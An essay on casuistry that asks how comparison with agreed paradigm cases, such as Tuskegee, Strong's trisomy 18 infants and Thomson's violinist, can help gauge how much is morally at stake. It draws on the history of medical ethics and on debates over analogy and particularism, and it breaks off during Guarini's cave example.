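# Judging ethical stakes by analogy to paradigm cases

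## Stakes, paradigm cases and casuistry

Casuistry is moral reasoning that resolves a new case by comparing it with settled ones. Its name comes from the Latin *casus*, "case". It flourished among Catholic theologians in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, fell into disgrace, and came back in the 1980s as a method in medical ethics. Casuists have mostly used such comparisons to decide what someone should do, but they might also help us judge how much is at stake in one situation relative to another.

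Suppose a hospital's ethics consultant has one hour left in the day and two requests for help. On one ward, a doctor plans to lie to a patient about his illness to lift his spirits. On another, a man with drug-resistant tuberculosis keeps leaving his room to wander the corridors and lobby, and the staff want to know whether they may lock him in. Both cases are slightly adapted from *Principles and Particularity* (Arras, 1994), an essay on how medical ethics came to work from cases.

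The lie is easier to judge than the locked door. As Arras observes, medicine now gives much more weight to respecting patients than to sparing their feelings, so the consultant could advise against the lie in a minute. Sensible staff will disagree about locking the door, because they must weigh the patient's liberty against the safety of everyone he meets. Even without settling that disagreement, the consultant can see that the door should get the hour, because the infection could kill patients, nurses and visitors, while the lie wrongs one man.

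A verdict is a judgement of what should be done in a case. The stakes are how much of moral importance depends on what people do in that case. A verdict can be obvious when the stakes are high, as when a child is drowning and a bystander can swim, and baffling when they are very low, as when two equally tired colleagues both want the last early shift. A situation may also be terrible and still have little at stake in this sense, if nothing anyone can do will change it.

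One way to compare stakes is with an explicit weighting function, which scores a situation on several considerations, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With scores x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the total is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. The consultant might score each case from 0 to 10 on danger to health and on interference with a patient's own choices, giving the tuberculosis case 8 and 4 and the lie 1 and 6. If both weights are 1, the tuberculosis case totals 12 and the lie 7. If she raises the weight on choice to 4, the lie totals 25 and the tuberculosis case 24.

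So the answer can depend on the weights, and philosophers have not agreed on any. A utilitarian can in theory convert everything into one measure, utility. Arras points out that the principles most medical ethicists use (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, justice) have no preset weights, so their users have to balance them afresh each time. Some critics call this arbitrary and ask for a theory that supplies the weights. Arras replies that none of these critics has shown any single-measure theory to be better than its rivals.

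The casuist instead compares the case at hand with a paradigm case, one whose moral assessment people agree on. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who revived the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), had in mind typical instances of cruelty or kindness, lying or truth-telling. Even a small child, they write, "knows at a glance" what is good or bad in these (quoted in Gaffney's 1990 review of the book). For a paradigm case to help gauge stakes, people would also need to agree on how grave it is, not only on who acted wrongly. The consultant could then ask whether the wandering patient is more like a gas leak that the hospital leaves overnight or a letter that a clerk sends to the wrong address, without having to write down a weight.

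### How exact a comparison has to be

Comparisons of stakes come in three strengths:

- An ordering: which of two situations has more at stake.
- An order-of-magnitude comparison: whether the two are close, moderately different or far apart.
- An exact ratio: a number for the distance, as in "this matters 7.3 times as much as that".

An ordering is enough if the consultant has to pick one request and her hour would make as much difference on either ward. It may not be enough when the worse harm is less likely. Suppose the lie is certain to happen, while the tuberculosis patient has a one-in-ten chance of infecting anyone tonight. The consultant then needs to know more than that an infection is worse than a lie. If she knows it is at least a hundred times worse, she can decide, on the usual assumption that a one-in-ten chance of a harm counts for a tenth of the harm, because the risk of infection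 is then at least ten times as bad as the lie.

If the gap were only about tenfold, the two requests would have roughly equal stakes, and an exact ratio could change the choice. But the ratio would also be least useful then, because someone who chooses wrongly between nearly equal stakes loses only the small difference between them. Rough comparison therefore needs only orderings and orders of magnitude.

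Each case in a chain can be close to the next even when the first and last are far apart. Ten steps that each raise the stakes by half multiply them by about 58 in total, though no single step looks large. A person who moves from each case to its nearest neighbour can therefore drift a long way without noticing. This is a reason to compare a new case with a fixed paradigm rather than with the previous case.

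Like the consultant, an AI agent that works unsupervised must constantly judge when a situation is serious enough to stop, when to ask a person, and which of two tasks to put first, often before anyone has worked out the right answer in either. A stock of reference cases is attractive because nobody can foresee every situation the agent will meet.

### Casuistry's first career

*The Return of Casuistry* (1996), a survey in the journal *Theological Studies*, argues that casuistry tends to appear when people face new problems that the old rules do not fit. Its best example is marine insurance, which a papal ruling of 1237 had for centuries seemed to forbid. By the early sixteenth century, Europeans were sending ships to the Americas and the East, and a ban on insuring them had become unthinkable. Merchants took the question to members of the University of Paris, including John Mair.

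The theologians started from a case that everyone already accepted, a ship's captain who secures the arrival of a cargo, rather than first looking for a higher principle. They asked how an insurer who guarantees the arrival of the cargo's *worth* differs from the captain, and found the two alike in what mattered. This let them separate insurance from usury and read the old ruling more narrowly.

English Catholics reasoned in the same way later in the century, when a priest who gave his name could lose his life. To decide whether he could lie about who he was, their writers turned to the Gospel story of the road to Emmaus, in which the risen Christ acts as though he means to travel on when he intends to stay. They used the story to distinguish lying from pretence. The Jesuits took up the study of cases for the confessional, and one of their leaders, Jerome Nadal, recommended an hour of it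 every day.

In the insurance and Emmaus cases, people used the settled case to reach a verdict on the new one. In the insurance case, for example, they reasoned that the insurer may do something because the captain may. The comparison didn't show how much was at stake in either case. Confession came closer to providing a scale of seriousness, because a confessor also had to set a penalty that fitted the sin, and the older manuals used the circumstances of an act to establish what sort of sin it was. But the gravity of a sin is a judgement on something a person has already done, whereas stakes concern a choice that is still open.

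Casuistry declined after 1650. Beauchamp (1994), in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, blames the method itself, because rival casuists could justify opposite conclusions and had no agreed way to show which of them was wrong. (Beauchamp co-wrote the leading textbook of the principles approach, so he is not neutral.) Blaise Pascal's satirical *Provincial Letters* of 1656–57 helped make "casuistry" an insult, which it largely remains. Catholic moralists went on writing about cases, but according to *The Return of Casuistry*, their manuals from the eighteenth century until the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s deduced answers from principles and no longer used cases as standards.

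### The commission that agreed on cases

The revival of casuistry grew out of the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, which the US Congress set up in 1974 to advise the government on research with fetuses, children, prisoners and people in mental institutions. Jonsen, then a Catholic priest who taught medical ethics in San Francisco, was one of its eleven commissioners. Toulmin, a philosopher and historian of ideas, worked on its staff.

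Toulmin was struck that the commissioners usually agreed on what to recommend, often in detail, but gave incompatible reasons, with Catholics appealing to Catholic principles and humanists to humanist ones. In his 1981 account, which Benjamin (1995) quotes in *The Value of Consensus*, the members knew what they were agreeing about but "could not agree why they agreed about it". When he retold the story in a 2004 oral history for the US health department (HHS), he put the usual number of dissenters at perhaps two out of eleven. He and Jonsen generalized from this experience in *The Abuse of Casuistry*, arguing that moral understanding lies first in recognizing particular cases and that principles come afterwards.

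The commission did adopt principles, and its Belmont Report of 1978 named three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. An anecdote from Beauchamp, who drafted the text, shows how little they had guided the earlier work. He told HHS that when he asked the commission's staff director what the three principles meant, the director was not sure, doubted that the commission was sure either, and said it was Beauchamp's job to find out. Jonsen told HHS that he had thought of the report as secondary to the commission's main business of recommending regulations.

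Still, the story is weaker evidence than its tellers take it to be. Gaffney complained that the book makes it hard to tell what happened in the meetings. The eleven commissioners could have agreed and still been wrong, yet Gaffney noticed that Jonsen and Toulmin assume the consensus was correct without explaining why or what "correct" would mean here.

Another, more mundane explanation for the agreement is that a commission has to deliver recommendations but not a shared philosophy. Benjamin cites the chairman of a later presidential commission on medical ethics, who held, with a co-author, that a body whose only power is persuasion must be nearly unanimous to have any effect, and that this forces its members to look for common ground. If the national commission faced the same pressure, its members had a strong reason to agree on cases and very little reason to agree on principles. Some of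 the contrast that impressed Toulmin may therefore reflect the commission's task rather than the way people think about morals.

The agreement was also about verdicts, that is, which research a scientist may do, on whom, and with what safeguards. Two commissioners could both vote to forbid an experiment even if one thought it an outrage and the other a minor abuse. Neither Toulmin nor Jonsen reports that the members compared how serious the cases were, or that they agreed about it.

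The whole commission, though, had one case in mind as a kind of outer limit. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service watched syphilis run its course in several hundred Black men in Alabama over forty years, without informed consent and without giving them proper treatment. Jonsen called it "a constant echo" in the commission's thinking. Toulmin described it to HHS as undoubtedly wicked, and for that very reason useful as a "backstop" against which the commissioners could compare the questions actually before them.

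That begins to sound like a reference point for stakes, though neither man describes anyone using it to measure how far other cases are from it. Toulmin also misremembered Tuskegee as a series of injections of cancerous material. He had forgotten most of the details but was still certain that the study was wicked. That may be harmless if a paradigm only has to supply a verdict, but comparing stakes requires knowing how many people the study harmed, how badly, and whether treatment would have helped them.

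The commission did once directly face a question of stakes. Jonsen told HHS that its work on children had nearly stalled over research that carries more than minimal risk, offers the child no direct benefit, and has only some extreme emergency to justify it. All the commission's principles seemed to forbid such research, but the members were thinking of polio and did not want to rule out the research that had led to its prevention. They had no general answer. Jonsen said one would have to wait for a real case, then ask how urgent it was and how probable the risks and benefits were. The verdict would therefore depend on how much was at stake, and his example of a need that might be great enough was polio, a disease everyone remembered.

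## How bioethical casuists reason from paradigm to problem

Jonsen's advice about emergency research on children was to wait for a real case and then examine it. *The Abuse of Casuistry* gave little guidance on how to do this, because most of the book was history. The early casuists had not explained their method either. They "simply went to work", as Tallmon (2001) puts it in *Casuistry*, an encyclopedia article on Jonsen's version of the method. After the book came out, Jonsen began to spell out the steps, notably in a 1991 essay for people who advise hospitals on ethics. Carson Strong, another medical ethicist, had published his own procedure in 1988. Doležal (2022), in *Introduction to Casuistry and Its Use in Clinical Ethics*, counts casuistry among the most widespread ways of reasoning in bioethics today.

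### Jonsen's three steps

Jonsen named his steps morphology, taxonomy and kinetics.

Morphology, the biologist's word for the study of form, means taking the case apart. Jonsen pictures a case as a set of circumstances around a centre of maxims, which are short moral rules of thumb such as "do no harm" or "relieve suffering whenever possible". Conflict between these maxims makes a case hard.

To find the conflict, the casuist works through four topics: the medical facts, the patient's preferences, the patient's quality of life, and the context, meaning the social and economic matters beyond the patient that the case affects. Jonsen had already used these topics in a 1982 handbook, *Clinical Ethics*, which he wrote with a physician and a lawyer. Students know them as the "four boxes", and the University of Washington's *Summary of Methodology* compares working through them to the history and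 physical examination that students use to work up a patient's complaint. Each topic leads to further questions. If a patient refuses treatment, for example, the consultant has to ask whether he understands what he is refusing and whether anyone is pressuring him.

Tallmon describes a man with a terminal heart condition who was on a ventilator. The tube bothered him so much that his doctors kept him heavily sedated. When they had earlier tried to wean him off the machine, his heart had stopped. His wife had to decide whether to leave him sedated, which would prolong his life, or let him have a few days to talk to his family.

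Tallmon uses the story for another purpose, but it fits the four topics well. Medically, the ventilator could delay the man's death but not cure him. He could not give his preferences, so his wife had to judge what he would have said. For his quality of life, the choice was between a longer period of incoherence and a short period of conversation. The context included a wife and a son who stood to lose their last chance to speak with him. The maxim of preserving life therefore conflicted with the maxim of doing what the patient would want. His wife chose the conversation because she thought he was "not really living, he's just existing".

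In the next step, taxonomy, the casuist lines up similar cases, from one whose answer is obvious to the one in dispute. The name comes from the Greek word for drawing up soldiers in a line of battle. In Jonsen's example, which concerns ending life support, the line starts with brain death, since nobody has a duty to treat a dead body. Next come patients in a persistent vegetative state, who are alive but show no awareness, and then patients with diminished mental capacity. The duty to treat becomes stronger along the line, and people disagree more about how strong it is.

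This line of cases is close to a scale of stakes. Treatment cannot benefit a brain-dead patient, so he has nothing at stake in whether it continues, and each patient further along the line has more. Other lines run in the opposite direction. Tallmon's main example of a paradigm is the Holocaust, from which a casuist would work outwards to less clear-cut racial wrongs. That paradigm is the gravest case, so less is usually at stake in cases further from it. Distance from a paradigm therefore indicates the stakes only if one knows which end of the scale the paradigm is on.

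Jonsen's line also sorts patients mainly by how much of their mind remains. The man on the ventilator could think and talk once the sedation wore off, so he would be far from brain death on this line, and the duty to treat him would be strong. Yet few people would blame his wife for her decision. A casuist would need a different line to make sense of it, perhaps one of patients who had refused treatment for themselves.

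Kinetics is about how confidence in the paradigm carries over to other cases along the line. Jonsen compares the paradigm to a moving billiard ball that sets a stationary one rolling. Circumstances determine how much confidence carries over. If a scan showed that a supposedly vegetative patient was aware of voices, for instance, doctors could no longer rely much on the comparison with brain death. Jonsen also thought that unprecedented circumstances could turn a marginal case into a paradigm. Brain death presumably became a paradigm this way, because before ventilators a patient's heart could not keep beating for long after the brain had died.

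Jonsen leaves the matter to practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*), the ability to see what is important in a particular situation. He has no formula like the one a physicist can use to calculate how fast the second ball will roll.

Casuistic reasoning ends in a judgement about obligation. Jonsen and Toulmin's *The Abuse of Casuistry* defined the aim as expert opinion on the "existence and stringency" of moral obligations. Stringency, or how strictly an obligation binds, comes in degrees, but it does not measure stakes. A bank clerk is strictly obliged not to pocket a customer's penny, even though almost nothing is at stake.

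### Strong's procedure

Jonsen's line starts from a single paradigm. Strong wants at least one for each option, so that every course of action has a case in its favour. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, whose program makes the kind of comparison that Strong's last step calls for, set out his procedure in five steps:

1. Identify the principles that bear on the situation, and the duties that people have because of their roles.
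2. List the courses of action that someone could take.
3. Identify the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ.
4. For each option, find a paradigm case, real or invented, in which that option would be justifiable, and name the principle that justifies it.
5. Compare the case at hand with the paradigms, and decide which of them it is closest to in its morally relevant features.

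The features in step 3 are factors, which count for one side of the question or the other. Some are either present or absent, while others, such as a patient's chance of survival, come in degrees. Principles appear in steps 1 and 4. For reasons like this, *Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts* argues that Strong's casuistry is not very different from making general principles more specific.

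### An infant between two paradigms

Strong's best-documented example, published in 2000, is the case of a newborn girl with trisomy 18, a disorder caused by an extra chromosome. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006), which argues against his method, retells the case in detail. The girl has serious heart defects, and her oesophagus does not reach her stomach. She has a 10% chance of surviving her first year, and if she did, she would have severe mental deficits. Her parents refuse an operation on the oesophagus and want the hospital to stop giving her food and fluids.

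Step 1 yields at least three norms, which the philosopher Henry Richardson named in an earlier, less detailed version of the case: do not deliberately kill, respect parents' reasonable choices, and benefit the patients in your care. In step 2, the main options are to treat the girl over her parents' objections or to do as they ask. In step 3, the features that matter most are how likely such an infant is to survive and how much mental capacity it would have.

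In step 4, Strong describes two more infants with the same defect of the oesophagus, whose parents also refuse treatment. One has Klinefelter's syndrome, in which a boy has an extra X chromosome. He would probably survive, with fairly mild physical abnormalities, an IQ 10 to 15 points lower than it would otherwise have been, and some behavioural problems, such as immaturity. Strong thinks the doctors should overrule this boy's parents. The other infant has anencephaly, in which most of the brain never forms, and Strong thinks the doctors should follow the parents' wishes.

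| | Klinefelter's syndrome | Trisomy 18 | Anencephaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | High | 10% for the first year | Almost none |
| Mental capacity | Slightly reduced | Severely reduced | None to speak of |
| Parents' refusal | Overrule it | In dispute | Follow it |

The girl's poor odds and severe mental deficits both make her case less like the boy's and more like that of the infant with anencephaly. Strong concludes in step 5 that her case is closer to the infant's. His rule is that whatever is justifiable in the closest paradigm is justifiable in the case at hand, so the doctors may do as her parents ask. He reaches this verdict without saying how much depended on the decision, and his procedure does not require him to say.

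The answer came easily because the girl was closer to the infant with anencephaly on both survival and mental capacity. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* argues that Strong leaves out the kind of news that complicates real cases, such as an ultrasound that finds none of the usual heart defects, or parents who have read online about children with trisomy 18 who reached their teens. A sound heart would improve the girl's odds of survival and move her closer to the boy on that feature, but she would still be near the infant with anencephaly on mental capacity. Strong's five steps include no rule for deciding which feature counts for more.

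A real case had already combined features in this way. The Court of Appeals of Tennessee's *State, Department of Human Services v. Hamilton* (1983) concerned Pamela Hamilton, a 12-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer. Her father, a lay minister in a church that forbids its members to use medicine, refused chemotherapy and radiation for her. The church apparently allows doctors to set broken bones, which is how a surgeon discovered the cancer. One of her doctors estimated her chance of long-term remission with treatment at 25 to 50% if the cancer had not reached her spine and at less than 25% if it had, and the judges were not convinced that it hadn't spread. Without treatment, she would die painfully within six to nine months.

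Pamela's odds may therefore have been nearly as poor as the infant's, but if treatment worked, she would recover with her mind intact. The court ordered treatment. A low chance of success did not by itself bring her case close to those in which parents may refuse treatment, because the outcome of successful treatment also mattered.

The judges also reasoned from other cases. Pamela's father relied on a Massachusetts decision about withholding chemotherapy from a patient who could not decide for himself, but the judges did not follow it because all of that patient's doctors had advised against the treatment. The state cited four cases in which courts had sided against parents, involving leukaemia, severe epilepsy, fluid on the brain that threatened to cause brain damage, and an arthritic knee. If a mother's faith does not excuse her from getting her child's knee treated, it is hard to see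 how a father's could excuse him when the illness is a fatal cancer. That argument works because the cancer is much more serious than the arthritic knee. The judges did not have to estimate how much more serious, since they only had to decide whether to order the treatment.

### Where the stakes come in

Severity and probability are the obvious first measures of how much is at stake. Strong and the Tennessee judges used them to place a case closer to one verdict or another. Reversibility could be used in the same way. If surgeons operate on the girl with trisomy 18, her parents and doctors can still decide later to stop treating her, but nobody can reverse her death. This counts in favour of operating, though *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* does not list reversibility among the features it reports from Strong's comparison.

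Strong's three infants can also be used to compare stakes directly. The infant with anencephaly has the gravest condition, but the doctors' decision matters least to it, because it will die soon and can experience little or nothing in the meantime. For the boy with Klinefelter's syndrome, a whole life depends on the operation. So the worse the infant's condition, the less is at stake for it in the decision. The girl falls somewhere between the two, probably nearer the infant with anencephaly if Strong is right about which paradigm she is closer to.

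Strong does not draw this conclusion, and some people would reject it. Someone who thinks a life with severe mental disability is worth as much as any other would discount the girl's stakes only because her odds are poor, and so would place her higher. The comparison also leaves out what the decision means for her parents.

More generally, closeness to a paradigm in Strong's sense depends on more than the stakes. Some of the relevant features concern how much depends on a decision, and others concern who is entitled to make it. Suppose an adult with Pamela's cancer and odds refused chemotherapy for herself. Her life would be at stake, as Pamela's was, but most doctors would let her refuse. To gauge stakes with Strong's paradigms, one would have to set aside the features that only settle who decides.

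A further difficulty is that the probabilities are often unknown. Lysdahl, Oortwijn and colleagues (2016), in *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions*, assessed six approaches to the ethics of new health technologies. They rated casuistry "fairly applicable" where moral values conflict, but "hardly applicable" where outcomes are unpredictable, because an analogy with an earlier case may hide the unpredictability. These ratings are informed opinion, based on the literature and their own experience rather than on a trial. Still, the worry fits Strong's example. Doctors can be almost certain what will happen to an infant with anencephaly. If they judge the girl's case "close" to that one, they may treat her future as equally certain and forget that she has some chance of living for years.

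### Whether the paradigms do any work

*Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* raises a more basic objection to Strong's reasoning about the girl. Strong defends his view that she is closer to the infant with anencephaly by citing her odds of survival and the extent of her mental deficits. Both would be reasons to withhold treatment even without the comparison. If these reasons justify the decision, the paradigms are only illustrations, but if closeness to a paradigm justifies it, the doctors are ignoring the details that make the girl's case different. The article recommends that they weigh the competing considerations openly and give their reasons. It adds that casuistry might need thousands of agreed cases, which nobody has, to cover clinical ethics.

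The complaint is fair as far as Strong's own argument goes, but it underrates what the two paradigms contribute. Reasons such as "severe mental deficits" and "poor odds" are vague. Anyone who accepts both paradigms has agreed that the boy's loss of 15 IQ points comes nowhere near justifying a refusal of surgery, while the almost complete absence of mind in anencephaly is enough. The paradigms therefore rule out some ways of weighing the considerations, including any that would let the boy die. They still leave a wide range of permissible weightings, so they cannot settle the girl's case alone. But people who weigh the considerations without any reference cases may not notice when their weights have become absurd.

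### Practical wisdom in a divided society

Casuists rely on practical wisdom throughout. Tallmon says they need it to decide which questions are relevant, which past experience applies to the present case, and how closely one case resembles another. *Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?* objects that this wisdom requires more than attention to the details of a case, because people also need some view of the goods at stake, that is, of what is worth protecting or pursuing. If they disagree about those goods, studying cases is unlikely to produce the consensus that Jonsen and Toulmin promised to policymakers.

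Two experienced doctors might know every fact about the girl in Strong's example and still disagree about which paradigm her case is closer to, because one thinks every human life is equally valuable and the other thinks the value of a life depends on what the person can experience. The first doctor might not even accept the anencephaly case as a paradigm if she believes hospitals owe food and water to every living patient.

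Casuists reply that people can agree about a case without agreeing on why. In *The New Casuistry*, Tremblay (1999) makes this argument to lawyers and would like them to adopt the method. In his view, a lawyer who starts from agreed cases need not know whether she is a Kantian, who puts duty first, or a utilitarian, who looks to the consequences. She can reason from duty in one case and from consequences in another, and be right both times. Jonsen and Toulmin compare a moral argument to a rope, which gets its strength from many strands, rather than to a chain of deductions from a single starting point. Someone who rejects one strand can still accept the conclusion. The members of the national commission had reached agreement in roughly this way, supporting the same recommendations for incompatible reasons.

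The reply is convincing for paradigms but less so for the cases people actually bring to a consultant, because these are usually further from the paradigm and, as Tallmon acknowledges, disagreement grows with that distance. A divided society can probably agree about the boy with Klinefelter's syndrome, but that agreement will not settle what to do about the girl.

People may need less common ground to agree on how stakes compare than to agree on a verdict. The two doctors could keep disagreeing about whether to operate on the girl and still agree at once that this decision matters more than which ward she sleeps on, because ranking two cases so far apart requires very little shared philosophy. But as soon as they compare the girl's stakes with the boy's, and ask how far apart these are, they disagree again about what makes a life valuable.

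### Zaner's complaint

Richard Zaner (1996), a professor of medical ethics at Vanderbilt University, objected in *Listening or telling?* to how Jonsen's method affects conversations at the bedside. Brummett and Muaygil (2021), in *Phenomenology, Saudi Arabia, and an argument for the standardization of clinical ethics*, report his complaint that a consultant who arrives with a set of categories will talk when he ought to listen, and so fails to respect the person who has to live with the decision. Zaner wanted consultants to ask probing questions until patients found their own "moral voice" and a way forward that they could live with. Later critics who share his worry imagine a consultant who decides, before meeting anyone involved, that he has a "futility case" (one in which further treatment would be pointless) and knows exactly how to handle it.

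Brummett and Muaygil think this is a false choice. They say a conscientious consultant both talks and listens, and can use general concepts without forcing them on anyone. Their evidence is mostly their own experience of ethics services, and one of them works as a consultant, so they are to some extent vouching for their own profession. They could have added that patient preferences are one of Jonsen's four topics, so a consultant who never asked about them would be applying his method badly.

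But Zaner still has a point about the order of the steps. A consultant who has already decided the type of case can ask about the patient's preferences and hear only the answers that fit the type. That may distort his view of the stakes as well as his verdict. Based on the medical chart alone, the wife of the man on the ventilator was choosing between a longer life and a few days for him, and the longer life looks like the much larger stake. She told the doctor that to her husband, life without his family's conversation was mere existence. If she was right, the few days were worth more to him than a longer time under sedation, and a consultant who had picked a paradigm before speaking to her would probably have picked the wrong one.

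## Deciding which similarities count

Strong's procedure requires a casuist to list the morally relevant features of a case, but it includes no test of relevance. Any two cases are alike in countless ways. The girl with trisomy 18 and the boy with Klinefelter's syndrome both have a chromosome too many, and they might have been born on the same Tuesday. Nobody thinks the Tuesday matters, and Strong gives the extra chromosome no weight in itself. The difficulty is easier to see with the argument from analogy written out in full:

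1. The paradigm case has assessment X.
2. The new case shares features F with the paradigm.
3. F is what makes X the right assessment of the paradigm.
4. No difference between the two cases defeats the transfer.
5. So X holds of the new case.

The philosopher Judith Thomson supplied a famous paradigm in 1971. A society of music lovers kidnaps a woman and connects her to a violinist, who will die unless he can use her kidneys for nine months. Thomson thought the woman may disconnect herself, and argued from this that abortion is permissible after a rape. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) reports the objection that disconnecting the violinist only lets him die, whereas abortion kills.

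Abortion differs from Thomson's case in other ways too, so it helps to compare two cases that differ only in how Jill gets free of Jack, the violinist. In both, she wakes up connected to him. In the first, she pulls out the tube and walks away, and Jack dies of his kidney disease. In the second, the tube is locked in place until Jack's heart stops, so she cannot leave unless she gives him a lethal injection.

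Let the first case be the paradigm and let X be "Jill may free herself". Many people accept premise 1, and anyone can check premise 2. Premise 3 is much harder, because it must specify why Jill may leave. If the reason is that nobody may take over another person's body, that reason also applies to the second case, and Jill may use the injection. If the reason is that she merely stops helping Jack, it does not apply to the second case, and the argument fails. Premise 4 offers no independent check, since nobody can tell whether the killing defeats the transfer without knowing why pulling out the tube was permissible.

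The legal scholar Cass Sunstein finds the same weak point in legal arguments. In *Analogical Reasoning* (2021), he divides them into five similar steps and says the crucial and most difficult one is finding the principle that explains the earlier decision.

### Principles and a little theory

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress would look to principles for premise 3. Jill's control of her body falls under respect for autonomy, and Jack's death under nonmaleficence, the duty not to harm. This helps, because it makes the kidneys and the death relevant but not Jack's skill on the violin. But both principles apply in both cases. Most people think the duty not to harm forbids killing more strictly than letting die, so it counts for more against the injection. The principles have no assigned weights, however, so they can't settle whether it counts for enough.

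Arras adds that principles need interpretation before they can guide anyone. Two people could respect Jill's autonomy and still disagree about whether it covers what she does to Jack's body to free her own.

Some philosophers, including David DeGrazia, prefer to make a principle more specific instead of weighing it against another. In Jill's case, "people may control their own bodies" could become "people may end an unwanted use of their bodies, unless they would have to kill" or, just as easily, "people may end an unwanted use of their bodies, even if they have to kill". Arras objects that choosing between such versions takes the same judgement as weighing principles, and Jill's case supports his objection.

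Beauchamp and Childress came to accept that cases can also correct principles. The first edition of their textbook had a chart that seemed to show justification running only from theory down to cases. By the fourth, they had embraced reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for adjusting principles and confident judgements about cases until they fit together. Someone who is sure that Jill may not inject Jack can therefore rewrite the principle to forbid it. But that person judged the injection before rewriting the principle, so the new principle did not help them decide.

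Arras calls casuistry "theory modest" rather than "theory free". He argues that even if philosophers agreed on a complete moral theory, it might not supply premise 3, because people who share a theory still disagree about euthanasia when they value biological life differently or expect different consequences. That leaves smaller pieces of theory to supply the premise, such as an account of why killing is worse than letting die.

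Even the distinction between killing and letting die is hard to draw. A doctor who switches off a ventilator at the patient's request seems to let him die, while a burglar who switches off the same ventilator kills him. If the difference is that the doctor was entitled to do it, then Jill lets Jack die only if she was entitled to pull out the tube. The distinction could not then explain why she was entitled to.

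### Rules tested on cases

In *Exemplary Reasoning*, Scott Brewer (1996) says that people get the rule they need from the cases. He describes a lawyer who looks at earlier decisions and guesses at a rule that would account for them, a kind of inference called abduction. The rule must then entail the result when combined with the facts, and it must sort cases in a way that some rationale can explain and justify.

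Brewer's example is *Mills v. Wyman*, an old Massachusetts case about a father who promised to repay a stranger who had already nursed his dying son, and then broke the promise. Courts did not normally enforce promises to pay for past favours. But some judges had enforced a bankrupt's promise to repay debts cancelled in bankruptcy, and had said that a moral obligation was enough to make such a promise binding.

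Chief Judge Parker agreed that the father had a moral obligation, but noticed that every earlier case involved a once-binding debt that the law had later extinguished. The father had never legally owed the stranger anything. So Parker narrowed the rule to require both a moral obligation and an earlier debt of this kind, and refused to enforce the promise.

One could treat Jill's cases in the same way, perhaps starting with the rule that a person may end an unwanted use of her body even if someone dies as a result. This rule fits the paradigm, and it permits the injection. Anyone who is confident that the injection is wrong can narrow the rule, as Parker did, to exclude killing. They then need to justify the exception. They might say that Jack has no right to Jill's kidneys but does have a right that she not attack him. An arbitrary exception, such as one for Tuesdays, would have no comparable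 justification.

Someone with no firm view about the injection is worse off, because the wide and narrow rules both fit the paradigm and each has a respectable rationale. Brewer accepts that his tests can allow more than one answer and rightly denies that this makes the reasoning arbitrary, but that doesn't help Jill.

Even when the lawyer applies her rule directly to the new case, the old case still matters as evidence for the rule. If people changed their minds about whether Jill may pull out the tube, they would lose their main reason to believe either version of the rule. Shecaira (2013), in *Analogical Arguments in Ethics and Law*, describes a debate over whether moral analogies are simply deductions from a rule like this, with Waller in favour and Govier and Guarini against. Alexander (1996), in *Bad beginnings*, goes further and calls analogical reasoning in law a "fantasy".

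### Agreement without a theory

Sunstein thinks premise 3 often needs less support than philosophers suppose. People can agree on a result, and perhaps on a modest principle that explains it, but on nothing deeper, much as the members of the national commission did. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. His lectures on the subject, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, open with John Stuart Mill's observation that people with different ultimate standards often agree about "secondary ends". Sunstein suggests that such agreements matter in democratic discussion as well as in court.

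A Kantian and a utilitarian might both accept that Jill may walk away from Jack, and that nobody has to let a stranger use her kidneys for nine months. The Kantian objects to the way the music lovers used Jill, while the utilitarian worries that more people would be kidnapped if kidnappers could count on their victims to stay.

The utilitarian and the Kantian may no longer agree when they consider the injection. The consequences are nearly the same in both cases, so the utilitarian has little reason to treat them differently. The Kantian may reply that Jill would now be attacking Jack, who had no part in the kidnapping. Their shared principle didn't cover how Jill gets free, and they had no reason to notice this until the second case came up. Incompletely theorized agreement may well be enough for a court that mostly sees cases close to its precedents, but it helps less when a case is new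 in the very respect on which people's deeper views differ.

### Judging each case by itself

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known moral particularist, denies that anyone needs principles to find out which features matter. He thinks moral questions have right answers, but that a feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another. For example, the pleasure people take in an event is usually a reason to hold it, but the pleasure of a crowd at a public hanging makes the hanging worse.

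A particularist could therefore look at Jill's second case and see that the killing is decisive there, without claiming that it would be decisive anywhere else. But she would have little to say to someone who looked at the same facts and disagreed. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, an article about legal reasoning, makes this kind of perception less mysterious by arguing that it draws on a person's knowledge and training. Lawyers have recognized training, but it is much less clear whose moral perception the rest of us should trust.

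It is also unclear how anyone could learn from cases if what matters in one might not matter in the next. In *Moral particularism and the role of imaginary cases* (2016), Jackson grants that particularists would face a serious objection if they could not explain moral education. Jackson draws on the philosopher John Dewey for an explanation, and uses Dewey's account of imagination to explain how a particularist could learn from invented cases like Jill's.

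Dancy can also reply that features count for or against an act by default. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he distinguishes this moderate view, on which context can reverse or cancel the default, from an extreme view, on which nothing is a reason except in context. On the moderate view, we can learn something about a third case from Jill's two, though never with any guarantee.

Particularists also have an explanation for why principles are so appealing. People who know that ducks lay eggs tend to assume that all ducks do, although drakes don't. Lerner (2013) and a co-author argue that people overgeneralize about morality in the same way. That might well explain the appeal of "all killing is wrong". It is a less convincing explanation of the belief that killing always counts against an act, because people still believe this when they accept killing in self-defence.

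### Guarini's cave

The Canadian philosopher Marcello Guarini defends claims of this weaker kind, which philosophers call contributory standards. In his version, a feature always counts in the same direction, but how much it counts can vary. Planning makes a bank robber's killings worse, for example, but it may make a killing in a just war less bad by keeping the violence under control.

Guarini asked in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) whether Dancy's view can explain why moral similarity comes in degrees. He later illustrated the point with a group of people trapped in a cave because a large man is stuck in the only exit. In one version they can escape only by killing him. In another they have to wound him gravely, and in a third they need only ask him to exert himself a little.

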